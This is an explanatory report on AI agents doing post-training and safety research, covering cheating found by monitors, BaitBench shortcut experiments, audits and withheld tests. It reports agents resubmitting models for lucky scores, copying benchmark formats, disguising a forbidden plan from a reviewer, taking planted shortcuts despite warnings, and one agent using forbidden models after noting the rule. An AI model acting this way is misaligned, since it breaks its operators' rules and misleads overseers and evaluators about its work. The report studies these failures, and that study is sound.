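In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer, and was allowed only to create training data. The early version had already had some alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had a set of about 2,400 examples. Training on them closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri was used both to guide the search and to score the final result, so the 65% is a development result, unlike the Petri results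 for the small models.

### Suspected cheating

After the runs on small models, a monitor read the record of each of the 1,601 attempts, including the agent's reasoning, and a second model reviewed whatever it flagged. They identified cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. Some involved more than one kind of cheating.

| Kind | Cases |
|---|---|
| Resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
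| Making training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer | 8 |

One agent correctly described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting can raise the best score by chance without improving the model, just as the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints looks better than it is. One such resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 was a winning method.

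This rate can't be compared with PostTrainBench's 12 flags in 84 runs, because Chen and colleagues counted single attempts, while a PostTrainBench run lasts up to ten hours and can include many attempts. Their monitor had also blocked some forbidden methods before training began.

### Instructions, audits and withheld tests

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add, and they have some effect. When Prasad and colleagues removed PostTrainBench's explicit prohibitions, they found cheating in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original rules. But an agent can lose track of a rule during a long task. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data. More than four hours later, after several failed attempts, it used them to do so.

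BaitBench, the main experiment by Prasad and colleagues, tests instructions on a larger scale. It consists of small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. One resembles predicting electricity use when the same households appear in the training data and the public test. The quantity to predict is

$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

where $x$ describes the case, $\beta$ is the general pattern and $b_e$ is a quirk of household $e$. An agent can look up each household's quirk in the training data, which improves its public score but is useless for the new households in a hidden test.

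Seven agents took such shortcuts in 60.2% of runs when the instructions only asked for the best score. That figure is open to dispute, since looking up a household is a reasonable way to follow those instructions. When the instructions specifically warned against such shortcuts, the agents still took them in 54.0% of runs, which is harder to excuse. The warning lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8% but made no significant difference to four of the others. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help either.

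An audit after the run can show what the agent did and catch what instructions fail to prevent. The verdict depends on the rules and the judge. PostTrainBench's judge would pass an agent that read the test questions and picked its checkpoint by test score, because the rules allow both. In BaitBench, two judge models agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but on the task with random labels, one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a monitor might miss more with agents that were.

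Using a withheld test doesn't require knowing what the agent did or intended. In BaitBench's two tasks that involve predicting a number, the typical error was 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one in runs judged to be cheating, and 0.01 higher in the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, which explains some of this difference, but the shortcuts would have failed on new data however the judges had classified the runs.

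A method can pass one withheld test and fail others. Chen and colleagues had one team optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, then tested its winning method on the other three.

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (the one optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | -11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

They conclude that optimising for one benchmark doesn't reliably produce a general fix, and a similar experiment with jailbreaks supports this conclusion. But the main study used InjecAgent as its held-out test for prompt injection. If InjecAgent had also been the only held-out test in this experiment, the narrow method would have seemed to work almost as well on unfamiliar attacks as on the benchmark it was built for.
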